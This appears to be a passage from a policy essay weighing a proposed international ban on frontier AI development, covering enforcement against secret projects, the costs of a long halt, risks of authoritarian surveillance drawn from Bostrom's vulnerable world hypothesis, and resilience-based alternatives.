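Supporters have a good case that governments could stop large, open projects. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in a month takes nearly 800 H100s, and projects at the frontier use many times more. Few companies make the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview. If the United States and China agree on a ban, they also have enough influence to get most other countries to join.

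They don't agree at present. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a government that believes this has a strong reason to cheat. The treaty proposal acknowledges that the political will for it doesn't exist, and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. According to Casar, some people in the industry object to the Sanders-Casar bill because it would impose a pause at home without waiting for an international deal. MIRI's estimate that an American pause would gain six months supports their objection. The bill would direct officials to seek an international ban, but American companies would have to stop before anyone knew whether China would agree.

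A secret state project is the hardest case. Estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China run from tens of thousands to about a million, so investigators can't account for all of them, and a hidden cluster of 800 chips would be only about 0.08 per cent of the highest estimate. Inspectors under a treaty would have the host government's formal cooperation, which American export officers in China lack, but it would help little if that government was running the project.

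Automation would also weaken the best method for detecting such a project, which is reports from employees. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee of a secret laboratory has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. With 1,000 employees, the chance of at least one report is over 99%. If AI does most of the work and the laboratory needs only ten people, that chance falls to about 5%.

Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone trained a model that could do much of AI research itself. After that, they wrote, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how companies train them, which would take "more invasive measures". They were confident that the treaty would work under the conditions of late 2025. The sponsors say that models have since begun to automate AI research. A treaty signed now would therefore probably need more monitoring of ordinary use than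 the draft describes.

If a country outside the agreement began building superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions. The draft also allows members to disrupt the project by other means, and compares this to past interventions against weapons programmes. Supporters should say openly that this could mean sabotage or military attack. A treaty without this threat might not deter a determined state, but the threat also means that a mistaken accusation could start a war.

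### What a long halt would cost

The treaty could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only once researchers had a record of solving problems with AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and there were strong controls on misuse. They accept that the world would lose useful AI in the meantime.

Opponents can fairly say that this loss could include lives, because better AI might speed up the search for new medicines. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, and that a halt delayed this by 20 years. The delay would result in 120 million deaths. If the halt also removed a 10% risk of killing all 8 billion people, it would save 800 million lives on average. If the risk was only 1%, the halt would save 80 million lives on average, fewer than the delay would lose.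 The two would be equal at a risk of 1.5%.

The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for a halt. It also assumes that the halt would eliminate the risk, though a treaty that broke down might only postpone it. But it shows why people who agree about the benefits of AI can disagree strongly about a ban. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. These figures are the researchers' opinions rather than measurements of the risk.

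The treaty's exceptions would reduce the loss. Existing models would remain available, and companies could still build specialised systems for medicine or transport. A general model trained under the treaty would probably be better than today's models of the same size, because methods would improve before the rules took effect. Still, the most valuable discoveries might not come from specialised systems, and the people who might have benefited from the missed discoveries would be unaware of the loss.

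### The risk of authoritarian abuse

Scher warns that governments could misuse the verification mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could apply them badly. He says some of the 28 mechanisms may turn out to be undesirable, and several would need extremely careful safeguards.

Opponents can argue that a government could use the ban against a scientist who criticizes it, by accusing her of forbidden research, searching her computer and questioning her friends. Much of the evidence would be secret. The body in charge of the treaty would initially have only two members, the United States and China, and China already censors research and the internet. The emergency may last decades, and the powers created for it would remain after the politicians who promised to use them carefully had left office.

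Scher and colleagues reply that continuing without a treaty is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research. They would limit abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, sharing control among several countries and requiring transparency.

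The argument about concentrated power is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but it doesn't justify every mechanism on Scher's list. Existing surveillance is a poor argument for adding more, and sharing control between two governments doesn't protect a scientist if both find her inconvenient. Independent courts would have to be able to reject searches, and researchers should be able to challenge a decision to monitor them. An authoritarian member state could formally agree to both conditions and still ignore them.

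Under 2025 assumptions, the treaty would spare most people from inspection. It would exempt home computers and cover owners of large numbers of chips and a fairly small group of experts. How long that lasts depends on the research ban. If algorithms kept improving in secret until a gaming computer could train a dangerous model, governments would have to either accept the danger or monitor people's own computers, which the treaty was meant to avoid.

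## The argument for universal surveillance and the replies

MIRI's draft treaty leaves home computers unmonitored. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if ordinary people could cause mass destruction with things they have at home, governments would have to watch everyone all the time. The paper is about technology in general and mentions AI only occasionally, but it shows what enforcing a ban might require if even one violation would be a catastrophe.

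### Easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

In his main example, Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb could have been made with a battery, a metal object and some glass. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

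In that world, Szilard couldn't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. The American government might close every university physics department, but some of the expelled students would work out the reason, and so would scientists abroad. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments would confiscate glass and batteries after the first cities were destroyed, and would enforce the ban with paid informants, frequent raids on homes and constant digital monitoring.

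Nick Bostrom says a technology creates a "Type-1 vulnerability" if it is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want to use it will very probably devastate civilisation. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. A technology that does more damage per attack can meet this definition even if it is harder to use. For example, most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but if the same team could make a germ that kills billions, a single success would devastate civilisation.

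The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will reach such a point, and that devastation will then be extremely likely unless governments become much better at stopping individuals and at cooperating with one another. The hypothesis also covers dangers that watching citizens does little to prevent, such as weapons that reward whichever state attacks first. Bostrom's own AI example, a race in which developers release superintelligence before it is safe, is mainly a danger of this kind.

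### Why stopping 99% of attackers may not be enough

Bostrom is most worried about what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them, so prison doesn't deter them. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would be lost. If they used a germ that kills billions, even one success would be intolerable. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 8,000, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000, assuming the attempts are independent, and no ordinary criminal law works nearly that well.

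### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. It uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer to explain, or dispatch a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. The authorities don't need to break anyone's encryption, because the tag records the screen and the keyboard. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name deliberately.

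His cost figure is an illustration, not an engineering estimate. He writes that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 a person a year. At today's population, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money by preventing ordinary crime.

The imagined system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom also suggests requiring several independent institutions to agree before the system can operate, and giving officials only the information they each need. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) has discussed a related idea, provably beneficial surveillance. Such designs could prevent a single corrupt official from misusing the system, but they offer less protection if one party controls all the institutions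 that must agree.

Bostrom worries that a dangerous discovery might come with only days or hours of warning, so a government could build a surveillance system in advance and keep it mostly switched off. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to activate it.

He doesn't recommend building it. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says that if it is true, that is one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he doesn't judge whether the reasons against are stronger. In a discussion of the online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, one commenter defends him as claiming only that mass surveillance would be necessary against a germ that could kill billions, but the paper's summary for policymakers makes a broader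 claim, that a general capacity to deal with inventions of this type would require worldwide surveillance in real time.

### Five premises

A full argument for building the system needs five premises.

1. Someone will eventually invent a technology that lets one person or a small group cause mass destruction.
2. Governments won't be able to keep it from such people by controlling a chokepoint.
3. Defences won't keep up.
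4. Surveillance of everyone would stop nearly all attacks.
5. The risk that surveillance leads to tyranny is smaller than the risk it removes.

Bostrom gives reasons to accept the first four for at least some possible technologies. He leaves the fifth open, so the complete argument goes further than his paper.

**Such a technology will exist.** Nobody has invented one yet, but that is only weak evidence about future inventions. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

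The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody. It then used nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people. So the motive exists, but the cult lacked skill. AI that supplied this skill would make the first premise much more likely to be true. But the hypothesis includes no date, so a safe century wouldn't refute it, and it can't by itself justify building anything this decade.

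In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look like pure luck. He wants researchers to map which technologies depend on which others, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that governments can see dangerous branches in advance. He points out that a mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part in detail. Such a map could help governments act early, but a good one would also show an attacker where to look, a problem Szilard also faced when he tried to warn his colleagues.

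A chokepoint may hold in biology. None holds in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, but only because he chose materials that are everywhere. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. An attacker with instructions from an open-weight model might then still have to order the DNA from a company that checks its customers. This intrudes on laboratories and their customers rather than on everyone. Bostrom favours starting with measures like these, though he warns that they cover only some dangers and may not last.

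The best chokepoint for AI is the supply of chips, but controlling it will stop working if better algorithms let people train dangerous models on home computers.

**Defences won't keep up.** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because it would have to be good enough in every area an attacker could exploit. But a defence can prevent a catastrophe without stopping every attack. Better air filters, masks and rapid vaccines might limit deaths to thousands from a germ that would otherwise have killed billions. Nothing comparable protects a city once a nuclear bomb goes off in it. The third premise is therefore much more plausible for some weapons than for others.

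The argument assumes that surveillance would work. To do so, the software would have to recognise a weapon that nobody had seen before and tell its maker from someone repairing a lamp. Mistakes would be a problem, as they are in message scanning. If each tag raised just one false alarm a year, officers would have more than 22 million recordings to review every day.

Every country would also have to take part. Bostrom compares a state that refused, even one that refused because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The fourth premise therefore requires both a camera around every person's neck and global governance strong enough to overrule any national parliament and compel its country to join.

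**Tyranny is the smaller risk.** Bostrom himself acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. A bad world government might also never allow anyone to try an alternative. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that AI could make such regimes last longer. Dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died, but an AI system that helps run one could keep it going after his death.

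*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the researcher Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with robust oversight "frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programs". But surveillance could also prevent some tyranny, since according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) it could help catch people plotting a coup as well as bioterrorists. It would be much less useful against a coup by the people who run the surveillance.

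Bostrom argues that if enough people get a chance to destroy a city, somebody will. The same reasoning applies to governments, because a surveillance system that has to run indefinitely gives each new government a chance to abuse it. If the chance of a lasting takeover were only 0.5% a year, the chance of one within a century would be about 39%.

He replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one that governments would rush to build in a crisis. This reply has some force, since the United States greatly expanded its surveillance powers within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001. But a panicking government could also use the careful system and remove its safeguards. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, so the fifth premise remains unproven and the argument doesn't justify building the panopticon now. The argument does support cheaper and narrower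 measures, such as checks on DNA orders.

### More enemies, and more emergencies

Ćirković also argues that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to totalitarianism, totalitarianism radicalises more people, and this seems to justify more surveillance.

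The mechanism is plausible, but a novel can't show how large the effect is, and Bostrom's assumptions suggest it might be modest. Because nobody knows even roughly how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a future technology, he estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. By the same logic, doubling the number would increase the risk by a similarly small amount. The circle would matter a great deal if oppression multiplied the number of attackers a hundredfold, or if it radicalised people with rare skills.

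Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question treating such dangers as a matter of security. A threat is direct, like an enemy about to attack, whereas a risk is a condition that might make harm possible later. Governments claim exceptional powers against threats. If they also claim these powers against risks, the emergency may never end, because some risk always remains. Hobson and Corry also ask who would decide what "humanity" needs, and fear that the result would be "the practices of a global security elite".

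This is a good objection to a permanent system that watches people for what they might one day be able to do, but it is weaker once somebody has destroyed a city and others are trying to copy the attack.

David Manheim replied in 2020 with a "fragile world hypothesis", in which civilisation becomes so complex that a combination of failures could bring it down. This could happen without anyone intending it, in which case the police would have no plotter to find.

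### Resilience as an alternative

Some critics of AI bans would put less effort into keeping dangerous tools from people and more into limiting the damage those tools can do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They contrast this approach, which they call resilience, with non-proliferation, which limits who can build or obtain powerful AI.

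Critics of non-proliferation argue that it is hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread, and brittle because one leak of a model's weights can defeat it. They say it can also leave society dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw affects everybody. They compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread quickly because so many machines ran Windows.

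Their approach would put many defences where attacks happen. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email service can check the message for signs of fraud when it arrives. Resilience can also require monitoring, though it is often less intrusive. For example, health officials can test a city's sewage for a new virus without learning who is infected.

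Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since made a more ambitious version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, and they want a broad set of defences in which resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". They don't reject every restriction, and accept that slowing change can gain valuable time. They have a professional interest in the subject, because the essay also announces their new research organisation, which will work on these questions.

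Work on resilience may be attracting money. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to making society more resilient as AI spreads. But when the foundation announced a pledge of that size in October 2025, the money was also meant for health research.

### Does control concentrate power?

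In 2023 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, warned that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power. He argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer, can't be made safe for every use, so governments should regulate what people do with it. If governments restricted the models themselves, he said, a few companies and officials would have the full versions while everyone else got limited products. Other groups would then try to steal the full versions or seize control of them.

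Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview was a small example of restricted access failing, since outsiders reportedly got in on the first day. But Anthropic chose to restrict access voluntarily, so the absence of a ban doesn't guarantee equal access.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned the same year that global controls on AI would require intrusive policing and could be more dangerous than the technology. His argument is persuasive against a worldwide ban on possessing software, but weaker against controls on large data centres, which inspectors can find without entering anyone's home.

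Supporters of restrictions have three main answers. The first is that power will become concentrated even without restrictions, because few companies can afford to train the leading models. MIRI's researchers think that an obedient superintelligence could leave a handful of people in control of the world. Restricting those companies would limit their power, unless the restrictions only kept out competitors, which would increase it. Howard's warning therefore applies much more to a licensing system than to a halt that binds everyone.

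They also argue that early controls may be less intrusive, because inspecting a few data centres now could avoid monitoring millions of home computers later. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that fear of misuse may lead governments to adopt intense surveillance and keep AI in the hands of a "trusted minority". A government that waits until dangerous models are widespread may be more tempted to take these steps.

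Finally, resilience takes time to build. According to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), American power, water and other critical services are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. That is a reason to invest in resilience, but also not to assume it will be ready in time. A temporary restriction could give hospitals and water companies time to repair their systems, provided they use it.

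### Evidence that could change minds

| Question | What would favour restrictions | What would favour resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI give an amateur the skills to make a biological weapon? | Novices with an AI model complete difficult laboratory work far more often than novices with a search engine | Careful trials of the latest models find little difference |
| Can defences keep up? | Attackers keep finding flaws faster than hospitals and power companies repair them | Losses fall even as freely available models improve |
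| Do chokepoints hold? | People without access to restricted chips or models stay years behind | Open-weight models match restricted ones within months |
| Do controls stay limited? | Courts block misuse, and inspectors stay out of private homes | Officials use the powers against critics or extend them to ordinary users |

Researchers can answer the first question fairly safely by giving novices harmless organisms to work with. They would have to repeat the trials as models improve, because a reassuring result from last year is weak evidence about this year's model. The last question could take decades to answer, and by then the powers might be hard to revoke.
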